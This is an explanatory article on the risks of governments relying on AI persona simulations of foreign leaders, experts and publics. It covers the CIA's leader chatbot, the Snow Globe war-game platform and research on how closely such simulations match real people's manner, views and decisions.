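# Risks of relying on AI persona simulations for strategic advice in government and other institutions

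## What is a simulated adviser, and who uses one?

A persona simulation is a language model set up to answer as a particular person, or type of person, would. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. The persona can be a foreign president, a trade lawyer, a dead general or a typical voter in some district. The simulation becomes a simulated adviser when an institution uses its answers in making a decision, whether the persona is an adversary, an expert or a counsellor.

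Governments have begun to try AI persona simulations. The best-known case is a chatbot at the CIA, the American foreign intelligence service, that plays foreign presidents and prime ministers for the agency's analysts. Analysts cannot readily question the real leaders, but the simulation answers in seconds. The risks arise when officials use its answers to make decisions. They may trust a fluent reply more than its accuracy warrants, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. An opinion that the model made up may also act as an anchor, a first figure or view that pulls later judgements towards it even when it is uninformative. The operator (the office or contractor that sets up and runs the simulation) can also change what it says without the users knowing.

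There is little direct evidence from inside governments. Intelligence agencies keep most of their experiments secret, and most research on how people take advice from machines is about other kinds of AI. How persona simulations work, however, is public knowledge.

### How a model comes to speak as someone

A persona simulation starts with a base model, which its developer trains on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of a word). The text includes speeches, interviews, memoirs and newspaper reports, so the model learns patterns in how well-known people talk and in what others have written about them. If a passage opens with a reporter's question to a French president, a reply that sounds like a French president is more likely than one that sounds like a football coach. Developers usually train the base model further so that it follows instructions and holds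 a conversation, but a persona simulation still relies on predicting the next token. The operator changes the text that comes before the answer to make a reply in a different voice more likely.

The main tool for this is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question and that the user usually does not see. The instructions may require the model to answer in the first person as a particular minister and never leave the role. A persona file accompanies the system prompt and contains the written description and documents that define whom the model should play.

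*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most concrete official account of this work. The team came from the CIA and In-Q-Tel, the nonprofit venture fund that the agency helped to found. Snow Globe is In-Q-Tel's platform for war games in which language models play some or all of the parts. To simulate historical foreign leaders, the team took public information on their political leanings, leadership style and ways of deciding from sites such as Wikipedia. The team also compared ways of controlling the simulations, and found that a written description placed directly in the prompt gave much more control than the choice of model did. A simulated leader can thus be based on little more than an encyclopaedia entry and what the base model learned in training.

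A persona file is short, and the base model's knowledge stops at the date of its last training text. Operators can supply more information through retrieval, in which a search program fetches documents for each question from a chosen collection, such as speeches, cables or intelligence reports, and adds them to the prompt. Brennan and colleagues gave some of their AI assistants curated document sets so that they could help with legal reasoning or a particular branch of intelligence work. The answers depend heavily on the collection. A simulated president based on public speeches will tend to repeat what the real one wants the public to hear, and what a leader says in private will enter the answers only if someone has obtained a record of it.

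Some operators may also alter the model itself through fine-tuning, which means training it further on selected text to change how it answers. To simulate a leader, they could use several thousand interview questions and the leader's actual replies. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its predictions move closer to those replies. Fine-tuning can capture turns of phrase that a description misses, but it takes more work than writing a prompt and produces no written instructions that a user could ask to read.

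None of these steps fully removes the underlying model's tendencies. In the Snow Globe tests, a small open model called Mistral 7B often drifted towards diplomatic negotiation even when its assigned persona would not have, and a larger model, GPT-3.5, did so less. Brennan and colleagues concluded that larger models often capture a persona with greater fidelity, meaning that the simulation's answers are closer to what the real person says or does. They had also tried to tailor assistants to individual players, using a survey of what each player wanted, and were surprised by how similarly the assistants behaved. Both models are several generations old, so the size of the diplomatic drift may not be a good guide to current systems. But an assigned character still competes with the model's existing tendencies, and the user sees only the combined result.

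### One president, two answers

Suppose a foreign ministry wants to know how Tomas Verel, the invented president of an invented country, Karvia, would react if the ministry's country closed its ports to Karvian grain. The operator writes a persona file with four entries. Verel trained as an engineer and took office in 2019. In a 2021 speech, he said Karvia never bargains under threat. In 2022, when another neighbour raised its grain tariff, he recalled his ambassador for eleven days and then signed a new trade agreement. An analyst adds, based on a single source, that Verel listens to his finance minister more than to his generals.

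The user asks what Verel will do in the first week. In one run (one complete answer or one played-out scenario), the simulated president replies: "I shall recall my ambassador tonight. Karvia does not bargain under threat. My finance minister will telephone yours before Friday." In another run, with the same file and question, he replies: "I shall shut the Ostra pipeline for three days. Karvia does not bargain under threat. My generals have urged this since the spring."

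| Statement | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Karvia does not bargain under threat | The speech of 2021, almost word for word |
| The ambassador's recall | The episode of 2022, which concerned a tariff and another country |
| The finance minister's call before Friday | One source's remark on whom Verel listens to; the model made up the call and the deadline |
| The three-day pipeline closure | Nothing in the file; the model supplied the pipeline, its name and the duration |
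| The generals' urging since the spring | Nothing in the file, and it sits badly with the analyst's note |

Both replies sound equally confident, so a reader who has not seen the file cannot tell the real speech from the imaginary pipeline. The better-grounded reply is not necessarily the more accurate one, because Verel may have learnt in 2022 that recalling an ambassador achieves nothing. The reader lacks provenance, the record of where a statement came from and how it was produced. The operator can instruct the model to cite the file, but the model writes its citations by the same process of prediction, so somebody still has to check them.

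The two runs part at their third word. For each candidate token the model computes a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of candidate i, the sum runs over all candidates j, and T is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Suppose that after "I shall" the model gives "recall" a probability of 60 per cent, "shut" 30 and "wait" 10, with T at 1. If the operator lowers T to 0.5, the probabilities become about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. At a T of 2 they become about 47, 33 and 19. The rest of the answer has to fit whichever word the program draws, which is how the generals came to urge a pipeline closure.

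An operator can run the same question through the model a thousand times and count the answers. If the simulated Verel recalls his ambassador in 600 runs, that 60 per cent reflects the model, the file, the wording of the question and the temperature. It is not yet evidence of what the real Verel would do. In this toy example, the operator could raise it to 78 per cent by changing one setting, without any new information about him. Treating the count as a forecast would require evidence of calibration, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

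### Counterpart, counsellor and public

The same technology serves three different purposes. A simulated counterpart stands in for a real person the user is dealing with, typically a foreign leader, whose intentions are mostly hidden. The user wants to know what that person will do. Later events can in principle show whether the simulation was right, but a government that changes its plans because of the prediction will often never find out.

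A simulated counsellor is an AI persona that advises the user's own side. It may play an expert in sanctions law, a historical figure such as Bismarck, or a temperament. Brennan and colleagues offered their players six temperaments: a Pacifist and an Aggressor, who preferred the least and the most aggressive course of action; a Tactician for immediate problems and a Strategist for long-term ones; and two further personas, one for detailed plans and one for the big picture. When a player asked the Tactician about Ukraine, the reply touched on the long term but focused on Ukraine's immediate role. No real Tactician exists for the persona to resemble, so it is better judged by the quality of its advice than by its fidelity. Bismarck is an intermediate case, because he left an ample record but it doesn't cover modern questions such as semiconductor exports.

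A simulated public consists of many personas. The operator describes hundreds or thousands of ordinary people by traits such as age, region and income, puts the same question to each persona, and reports the totals like survey results. The operator can check these results directly by asking real people the same question, but institutions may be tempted to buy the simulation to avoid doing that.

An official who moves between these roles can easily apply the wrong standard. A lively argument from a simulated expert may be useful even if no real expert would have made it, because the official can examine it, but a lively threat from a simulated president is useful only if the real president would make it.

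### The CIA's leader chatbot

The first public report of the CIA's chatbot was a New York Times story of January 2025, available in full as The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). According to the story, the agency had spent two years developing a tool that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The tool helps with the older job of compiling profiles of leaders to predict their behaviour. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, called it "a fantastic example of an app" that the CIA had brought into use faster and more cheaply than usual.

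The tool's existence is well established, because a named official discussed it on the record, but his praise was for the speed and cost of building it. The agency had reasons to advertise, since the story was about its efforts to buy more technology from private companies. Juliane Gallina, its head of digital innovation, said the CIA had declassified some material so that firms could compete for contracts. None of the officials claimed in The Star's text that the chatbot predicts well, described a test of it or named a decision it had informed. Nover noted in *Can the CIA’s AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* that the CIA had not disclosed the underlying technology, any contractors, or the steps it takes to keep the conversations secure.

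Other writers soon added details that the officials had not given. Futurism described models trained on intelligence as well as public information, whereas the Times had mentioned such material only as the source of the analysts' own profiles. OSINT Daily's *Inside the CIA’s Secret Chatbot* (2025), a February 2025 blog post by a writer of spy fiction, describes a chatbot that takes in real-time intelligence, runs several simulations at once and ranks the possible responses by likelihood. According to the post, the agency also used it to predict the Taliban's moves during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. That withdrawal ended in August 2021, and by the Times's account the CIA started work on the tool more than a year later, so there is good reason to doubt the post's other claims.

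In April 2026 the story circulated again as news. *В ЦРУ ИИ "клонировал" Путина, Си Цзиньпина и других мировых лидеров*, a Russian article carried by VPK.name, dated the tool to 2026 and attributed to Mulchandani a list of the leaders it copies, which included Vladimir Putin, Xi Jinping, Kim Jong Un and Mojtaba Khamenei, described as Iran's supreme leader. Mulchandani cannot have said this to the Times in January 2025, when Khamenei's father still held that office. News.ru's *ЦРУ создает «клонов» мировых лидеров* credited Politico, perhaps through confusion with a Politico report on a different CIA announcement that month. Some reports that spring added that the tool is run thousands of times and ranks the outcomes. Neither claim is absurd, but neither is attributed to a named official, and the ranking had already appeared in the spy novelist's post.

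The Russian commentator Andrei Klintsevich claimed, without giving a source, that CIA staff rehearse pressure and blackmail on an artificial Putin. His article reached Arabic readers through Al Jazeera's *نسخة رقمية" لبوتين في مختبرات أمريكية.. صراع خفي بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. It shows that people in Russia have heard of the tool and assume the worst of it, though it can be set aside as evidence about the CIA.

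The CIA announcement that Politico did cover concerned a different kind of system. On 9 April 2026 the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the CIA would build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), these would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's professional standards and flag trends, but would not do the analysts' thinking for them. Ellis also said that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) gave his timetable as two years and said that a machine produced the report with no human involvement, a stronger claim than Defense One's. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into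 all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, reported his assurance that humans would still make the important decisions. None of these accounts mentions simulated leaders. An assistant that drafts a judgement and a chatbot that plays Xi Jinping could well end up in the same software, but Ellis did not announce that.

### Other uses, and some near misses

Simulated counsellors are the best documented role because Brennan and colleagues published how they built theirs and In-Q-Tel put the source code online. However, this documentation covers an unclassified research project. It shows that intelligence officers have played games with simulated counsellors, but not whether anyone has consulted one about a live operation.

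A much simpler form, a persona described in one line, may be far more common. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, an interim study by a research and advocacy group that looked mainly at Germany, Switzerland and Britain, found that some guidance and training for officials recommends prompts such as "act as an experienced policy researcher in social welfare". Anyone with a chatbot can write such a prompt, and many officials have access to one. In the summer of 2025, the British government's in-house chatbot, Redbox, had over 6,000 users who sent 30,000 messages a week, before the government closed it that autumn in favour of commercial products. Nobody outside the government can say how many of those messages included a persona.

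Attempts to find out what officials ask chatbots have had little success. The magazine New Scientist obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT. They were simple questions, such as which podcasts he should appear on. The government rejected broader requests as "vexatious". In Germany, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told an interviewer that he often spends one to two hours a day with chatbots to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked his ministry for the prompts, it replied that he had used no chatbots in his capacity as minister. An inventory that relies on official disclosure will therefore miss most one-line personas.

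The closest Chinese case is a "virtual commander" at the Joint Operations College of the National Defence University in Shijiazhuang, though it is at most loosely related to a simulated adviser because its job is to command. The South China Morning Post reported that it mirrors a human commander's experience, thought patterns and personality, including the flaws, and that researchers under the senior engineer Jia Chenxing gave it supreme command in large computer war games. The research is well attested, since they published a peer-reviewed paper on it in May 2024. They confined the system to the laboratory, and BGR (2024) observed that China may forbid the use of AI to lead armed forces. It is uncertain whether a language model drives the virtual commander. If none does, it is an older kind of simulation with a similar aim.

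Defense One (2025) reported that the Chinese military wants language models to produce realistic operational simulations and training scenarios, and that a laboratory at the People's Armed Police Engineering University has combined one with a virtual assistant for planning tasks. It is unknown whether any of these systems play named foreign leaders. Officially, machines will not take over command, but *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) suggests that this promise, made in the military's own newspaper, may no longer hold.

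Diplomats have described several tools that resemble simulated advisers but are not persona simulations. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built himself what he calls a second brain. As Mint's *Singapore’s top diplomat has been talking about the uses of AI* explains, it turns transcripts, speeches and other material, much of it his own, into a searchable database. He uses it to find things, though the collection would make an excellent persona file for a simulated Balakrishnan. Kirill Dmitriev, an envoy of Vladimir Putin, has recommended giving an AI model the data for a diplomatic agreement and asking how the text could better reflect Russia's position, but he added that the results must be verified every time. Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower* points out that he did not say whether he had used AI this way himself. Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of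 America's foreign policy?* (2025) mentions experiments at the American State and Defense departments and British work on using AI to plan negotiation scenarios. A negotiation scenario needs someone to play the other side, and a persona simulation could fill that role, but the report does not go into that detail.

Albania's Diella is a system for handling public procurement, according to AlgorithmWatch. It often comes up in discussions of simulated advisers because the Albanian government gave it the title of minister. It is not a persona simulation, since nobody consults it to learn what a particular person would think. An Albanian actress has gone to court over its use of her likeness without her consent, but the system does not simulate her opinions.

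ION, which Romania's prime minister Nicolae Ciucă presented in March 2023 as an honorary adviser, is harder to classify. It was meant to collect what citizens wrote online or sent in and summarise it for the cabinet. In a sense it represented the public, but it was supposed to report opinions people had expressed, whereas a simulated public generates opinions that nobody has expressed yet. The launch shows what the government intended, but it is not evidence that ministers acted on the summaries.

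Companies such as Aaru in the United States and Electric Twin in Britain now sell simulated publics to customers who would otherwise have to commission a survey. The evidence for such sales usually comes from the vendors themselves, so government purchases are among the less well documented uses. Uses on company boards are also among the less well documented. In 2014 the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board, and in 2024 the Abu Dhabi conglomerate International Holding Company appointed an AI observer, Aiden Insight, without a vote. Both appointments made good publicity. Both firms presented their systems as data analysts with a place in board meetings, so the systems count as simulated counsellors only under a loose definition.

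### Profiles and voter types

Governments studied the minds of foreign leaders long before language models existed. In 1943 the American wartime intelligence service commissioned the psychoanalyst Walter Langer to write a psychological study of Adolf Hitler. The CIA later produced such profiles regularly, and it gave President Jimmy Carter profiles of Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat before the Camp David talks of 1978. Readers can question the author of a written profile, and the author can state where the evidence is poor. A simulation that speaks as Begin loses both advantages unless the operator restores them, because it answers in character and Begin would not have discussed the evidence behind a portrayal of himself.

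The simulated public also has a precedent in the work of the Simulmatics Corporation, which the advertising man Edward Greenfield founded in 1959 with social scientists such as Ithiel de Sola Pool. The company bought old opinion polls and sorted the respondents into 480 types of voter by region, religion, party and similar traits. It then computed how each type's votes might shift if a given issue dominated the campaign. Democrats received its reports in 1960, including one on how John F. Kennedy should deal with hostility to his Catholicism. The company claimed that it had helped elect Kennedy, but his staff denied having relied on it. The historian Jill Lepore, who told the company's story in *If Then* (2020), doubted that the campaign had learned much from the reports.

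Later in the decade, Simulmatics went to Vietnam under contract to the Pentagon's research agency. Its staff interviewed villagers and studied propaganda and the population's loyalties. The work disappointed its sponsors, and the company went bankrupt in 1970. Its election model had faults, but each simulated voter type was based on answers that real people had given to pollsters, and a patient analyst could trace a result back to those answers. Persona simulations lack this advantage because analysts cannot similarly trace a language model's answer to the texts that shaped it.

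### Why officials want them

Officials cite speed and low cost as the main benefits. Mulchandani praised how quickly and cheaply the agency had brought the leader chatbot into use, and William Burns, then the CIA's director, told the Times that better models had helped analysts digest an "avalanche" of open information. Defense One reported that the Chinese military hopes to run its simulations with a fraction of the time and manpower they take today. The CIA article *Emergent Intelligence* (2025) argues more broadly that teams combining AI's computing power with human judgement help most where a situation changes fast and planners must look ahead.

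The more interesting argument for these simulations is that they allow rehearsal. A human war game takes weeks to organise, whereas a simulated opponent can replay the same crisis the next morning with one detail changed. Brennan and colleagues stress that such games give officers an unclassified setting where mistakes do no harm, and they connected Snow Globe to a collection of 496 historical crises to use as scenarios. They even count the models' tendency to invent plausible falsehoods as a benefit, because games should include events that no one planned. That is reasonable as long as everyone remembers it was a game. The invented pipeline in the Karvian example would be useful in an exercise, because the players would have to think about energy supplies, but it would be misleading in a briefing.

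Institutions may also turn to simulated advisers because they lack experts. A foreign ministry may have dozens of specialists on China but only one, currently on leave, on a country that has just had a coup. A simulated expert or colonel is available immediately, at any hour and in any language. This is a strong argument for using one, since the alternative may be no advice at all. But where experts are scarce, the written record is often sparse too, so the model has to fill in more, and the ministry has no specialist available to spot what it invented.

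Officials who promote these tools know that the tools make things up. In 2024 Mulchandani advised treating generative AI as a "crazy, drunk friend" who can offer insight but is also prone to bias and fibbing (Fortune, 2024). He was talking about chatbots in general, but the warning also applies to a persona simulation, which is a chatbot imitating a particular person, such as the president of Karvia.

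## How well does a simulated person predict the real one?

A simulation can match a real person in manner, in stated views or in actual decisions. A simulated Tomas Verel might speak in his clipped way and answer a reporter's question about grain tariffs as he would, yet still be wrong about whether he will recall his ambassador. Most strategic advice depends on the decisions, and Verel's manner and stated views are useful only so far as they help to predict them.

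But manner is the easiest of the three to reproduce, and the only one a user can judge while reading the reply. Researchers have tested all three by simulating people whose real behavior is easier to check than a president's, such as survey respondents, local officials and members of a parliament.

### Manner

In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) used public Zoom recordings to simulate officials of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand. They fine-tuned three open models on the transcripts, which came to about 1.72 million words, wrote a profile of each official, and had the simulated officials hold entire meetings.

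To measure likeness, researchers trained a separate program for each official to distinguish that person's real remarks from everyone else's, then counted how many simulated remarks it classified as genuine. The share was 26 to 38 per cent for models given only prompts, depending on the model, and 51 to 61 per cent after fine-tuning. In a harder test, a program had to identify the speaker from among all the officials, and it matched the fine-tuned models' remarks to the right official only 20 to 33 per cent of the time. The simulations often produced remarks that an official might have made, but these were seldom distinctive enough to identify that official.

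Crowdworkers then saw short excerpts from a real meeting and a simulated one side by side. They picked out the real one 45.5 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. They presumably did not know the officials, so a colleague might have done better. Fine-tuning also made the simulated boards up to 3.6 times as likely to attempt a vote, as real boards do. But Merrill and Srivastava did not check whether the simulated boards voted as the real ones had, and they list "stronger decision-level validation" as future work.

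*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) cites earlier research in which people often found a model's impersonations of politicians more authentic than the politicians' own answers. An analyst's impression that a simulated president sounds right is therefore very little evidence that its predictions are accurate.

### Stated views

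The best-known test of stated views is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and did so again two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview transcript and asked it to answer as that person would.

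Few people answer a long survey the same way twice, so a simulation can hardly be expected to match them perfectly. The 2024 version of the study therefore reported a normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = share of answers that the simulation matches / share of answers that the person repeats two weeks later

By this measure, simulations given the interviews scored 85 per cent, while those given only demographic facts such as age and race scored about 70 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that the 85 per cent is not a raw rate of agreement. In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues repeated the test with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives their raw figures, and its last column divides each by 79.5 per cent, the participants' own consistency.

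| What the prediction used | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer to each question, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| A paragraph that the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

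Normalised accuracy makes weak simulations look good. Giving everyone the most common answer requires no knowledge of the individual, yet it scores 75 per cent. A more informative measure is how much of the gap a simulation closes between the raw accuracy of that guess (59.3 per cent) and the person's own consistency (79.5 per cent). The richest simulation, with a raw accuracy of 72.8 per cent, closes about 67 per cent of the gap. A simulation based on the interview alone closes half of it, and one based on demographic facts closes about 5 per cent.

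Detailed self-reports thus help to predict what someone will say, while a short description barely helps. The simulations still matched 67.1 per cent of answers even after the researchers removed 80 per cent of each interview at random. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, which develops such simulations, but they designed the study and collected the data before then.

A persona simulation that draws on one real person's data often goes by the name of digital twin. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave digital twins a harder test. Each twin had its human's answers to more than 500 earlier questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. The researchers then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from luxury goods to hiring by algorithm, and compared the people's answers with those of their twins.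 They scored each answer as follows:

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their simulated twin answers 6, the twin's accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers and 0.734 for the same model with no information about the person. With only 14 demographic facts, the model scored 0.746, so the full twins' extra 500 answers improved accuracy by only 0.002, a difference that may be due to chance.

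The twins did somewhat better at telling people apart. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged 0.20 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), compared with 0.08 for the model given no information about them. Peng and colleagues liken 0.20 to the correlation between height and intelligence. Correlation can improve without accuracy improving. If two people rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7, and their twins answer 3 and 5, the twins' answers are in the right order but each is still a point off. Correlations were lower on political questions and on questions where people care how their answers look, and much of what a politician says in public fits both descriptions.

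The two studies' results differ partly because their tasks differed. Park and colleagues predicted answers to standard questions about attitudes from interviews and surveys that covered similar topics. The twins had to extend a person's earlier answers to unfamiliar material. A foreign ministry's question about a new crisis is more like the second task. The model matters too, and Park and colleagues used a newer one. But Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and got their best overall results, a correlation of 0.23, from the older GPT-4.1.

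Groups seem to be easier to predict than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a small model that predicts how the opinions of groups differ. The model got the direction of the difference right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for a conventional statistical model that used demographic data. Claude Opus 5 managed 82.9 per cent with a few examples in its prompt. This is encouraging for simulations of the public, but a group's average can hide errors about its members because they cancel out, which doesn't help when simulating one person, such as a president.

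### Decisions

Parliamentary votes are a good test because they are real decisions with a public record. Kreutner and colleagues used Llama 3 to try to predict how each of 710 members of the European Parliament had voted in 47 important votes in 2024. The prompt gave the member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European political group, along with speeches from the debate with the names of speakers and parties removed. The model could answer "for", "against" or "abstention". The researchers chose Llama 3 because its training data ended before the first vote, so it could not simply recall the results.

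About 77 per cent of the recorded votes were in favour, so a program that always predicts "for" is right 77 per cent of the time. Kreutner and colleagues used a measure that gives such a program less credit. For each of the three options, let p be the share of the model's predictions of that option that were right, and r the share of actual votes for that option that it found. The F1 score of the option is:

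F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

The weighted F1 score averages the F1 scores for the three options, weighting each by how common that option was. If a program always predicts "for", p is 0.77 and r is 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.87 for that option and 0 for the others. Its weighted score is 0.77 × 0.87, or about 0.67. The best simulation scored 0.793, which is better than always predicting "for", but by much less than a score near 0.8 might suggest.

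Most of the gain from adding personal details came from the member's national party. In tests with a smaller model, the name alone scored 0.681, the name and national party 0.722, and all the details together 0.728. Replacing the list of details with a summary of the member's Wikipedia article slightly lowered the best model's score, to 0.779. Real members mostly follow their national party, so relying on party is a sensible way to predict them. It is less useful for predicting a prime minister in a crisis, who has to decide what the party line will be.

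The model almost never predicted abstentions, and it did worst on groups at the edges of the political spectrum. Members often abstain when their national party and their European group disagree. Kreutner and colleagues suggest that the simulation misses these abstentions because it faces no consequences for voting the wrong way. They also warn that the model sometimes used accurate details from a politician's life to give a plausible case for a position the politician had not taken. Llama 3 is now old, and a newer model might predict votes more accurately, but its training data would probably include the 2024 results.

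Park and colleagues tested smaller decisions, for which participants could earn real money. In five economic games, people chose, for example, how much to share with a stranger or whether to trust one. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations given demographic facts missed a person's choice by an average of 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. Simulations given both the interview and the survey answers missed by 0.29, although the same material had improved the simulated opinions. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first choices by only 0.21, so there was some stable behavior to predict.

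Part of the problem was that the simulations behaved too rationally and tended to choose the option that earned the most. The same fault appears when a model plays Russia in a war game. Park and colleagues think that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. The games involved small sums and ordinary Americans, so they are weak evidence about presidents. But they do show that testing a simulation on speeches and interviews does not establish how well it predicts decisions.

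### Why a head of government is harder

Researchers can't interview Kim Jong Un for two hours about his childhood and then survey him, as Park and colleagues did with their participants. In that study, the interviews contained direct answers to about 10% of the survey questions and gave grounds for inferring the answers to another 40%. Simulations of leaders usually rely on speeches instead. Speeches may be as informative on the subjects a leader likes to talk about, but they are a much weaker guide to how he would respond to a blockade.

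A leader also has private information that the persona file lacks. Verel may know that Karvia's grain stores are nearly empty or that his generals are plotting against him. Either fact could decide his response, and even a perfect copy of his personality would get the answer wrong without it. He also has reason to mislead. If he intends to give way, he will get better terms by sounding immovable for as long as possible, so a simulation that repeats "Karvia does not bargain under threat" may be repeating a bluff. Survey respondents sometimes shade the truth to look better, but they seldom plan their answers to deceive an opponent.

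There are also few comparable decisions to test against. Suppose Verel has faced ten similar trade disputes and the simulation predicts seven of his responses correctly. The 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard measure of uncertainty, puts its true success rate between about 40 and 89 per cent. All ten disputes would also have to postdate the model's training data, which may otherwise include what Verel did. Most heads of government will never make ten comparable decisions that meet this condition, whereas the European Parliament provided 27,770 individual votes.

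The training cutoff also causes problems in ordinary use, because a leader who has since fallen ill, lost an election or replaced his advisers may act differently from the person in the training data. Retrieval can supply recent news, but the operator still has to notice which changes matter.

Leaders are in some ways easier to simulate than survey respondents, because journalists and scholars write far more about them and because laws, budgets and allies limit what they can do. Party membership has predicted European votes well, which suggests that a person's position can be a better predictor than their character. But an analyst can take account of budgets and alliances without using a chatbot that speaks in the first person.

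### The pull towards the default character

The training that teaches a model to hold a conversation also teaches it to play a particular character, a helpful and harmless assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and asked every role the same 240 questions. They then averaged the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads and writes, over each role's answers. This gave them one vector, or point in space, for each role.

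They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of points differs most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or dramatic characters such as the bard and the trickster to roles such as the reviewer, the analyst and the consultant. The default assistant was almost at the very end, beyond most of the roles. Lu and colleagues defined an "Assistant Axis" as follows:

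Assistant Axis = average activation of the default assistant − average activation of all the roles

When Lu and colleagues shifted a model's activations away from those typical of the assistant, it took on other roles more fully, and when they shifted them further, it often became mystical or theatrical. Without a shift, a model told to be a lawyer would typically offer legal advice while still calling itself a language model. Resemblance to the assistant is therefore a large part of how these models represent characters, but this does not prove that the models make every character more like the assistant. Lu and colleagues describe the models as only loosely tied to the assistant, and some emotional conversations moved them away from it.

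Peng and colleagues provide more direct evidence of a pull towards the model's default answers. They measured the average distance between sets of answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Personal details moved the model some way towards the individual, but the full twins were still 0.252 away from the people they represented and only 0.175 away from the same model with no information about a person. They were 0.132 away from twins that had only the demographic facts. The twins also varied less than the real people on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

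With rich data and a newer model, a simulation can match the real person more closely than it matches a generic simulation, at least on survey answers. Park and colleagues found that simulations given only demographic facts agreed with a generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and with the real person 61 per cent. When the simulations were given interviews and surveys, agreement with the generic simulation fell to 64 per cent and with the person rose to 73 per cent. Simulations are therefore most likely to give generic answers when the operator knows least about the subject, which is the usual situation with a secretive leader.

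In some models, the errors also lean in a political direction. When asked to vote as an ordinary assistant, the larger Llama model in Kreutner and colleagues' study supported 43 of the 47 proposals, much like the centre-left and liberal groups. When the researchers replaced the real speeches with invented ones that took the opposite side, simulated members of the centrist groups mostly kept their votes, while those on the far left and far right changed theirs much more often. The personas' votes were therefore more stable when they matched the model's default view. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier studies that models default to progressive positions when they have no persona instructions.

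That lean may be shrinking. In Park and colleagues' 2026 results, the simulations differed from the participants by at most 0.03 standard deviations in either political direction. Simulated opinions can also drift over time. *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents* (Torkayesh, Offermann and colleagues, 2026) simulated 514 German survey respondents over 16 quarters, starting each simulation with the person's real answer about a planned phase-out of new combustion-engine cars. Even with no new events, many simulations moved towards the strongest support for the policy, and they shifted more sharply when instructed in German than in English. The researchers did not compare the simulations with later answers from the real people, so the drift could match a real change in opinion. But the difference between languages must come from the simulation, because the real people never saw the prompts.

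*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that when models role-played fictional characters, they portrayed them less faithfully the less moral the characters were. They did worst with traits such as "Deceitful" and "Manipulative", which conflict with the models' safety training. A model's general conversational skill did little to predict how well it played villains. The tests covered fictional characters and not foreign leaders, but the leaders an intelligence service most needs to simulate are those who lie to it. A simulation that made such a leader polite and reasonable could make a dangerous policy look safe.

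### Does an "expert" label improve the facts?

A simulated expert should be judged by whether its advice is correct. The prompts for officials that AlgorithmWatch found give the chatbot an expert's role, which implies that the role improves its advice. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested that idea on six open models with 12 personas, eight of them experts in fields such as mathematics and writing.

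On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, a model answered 71.6 per cent of questions correctly with no persona. A very short expert persona reduced this to 68.0 per cent, and a long one to 66.3 per cent. In one example, a small model with no persona correctly gave the probability that two dice total at least 3 as 35/36. When given a mathematician's persona, it miscounted the outcomes and got the answer wrong.

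When another model judged written answers in eight categories, however, the longer personas raised the scores in five, including writing and extracting information from text. Hu and colleagues attribute much of this to clearer structure and a more suitable tone. They suggest that a persona prompt encourages the model to follow instructions at the expense of recalling facts. An official may therefore receive a briefing that looks more professional but contains slightly more mistakes.

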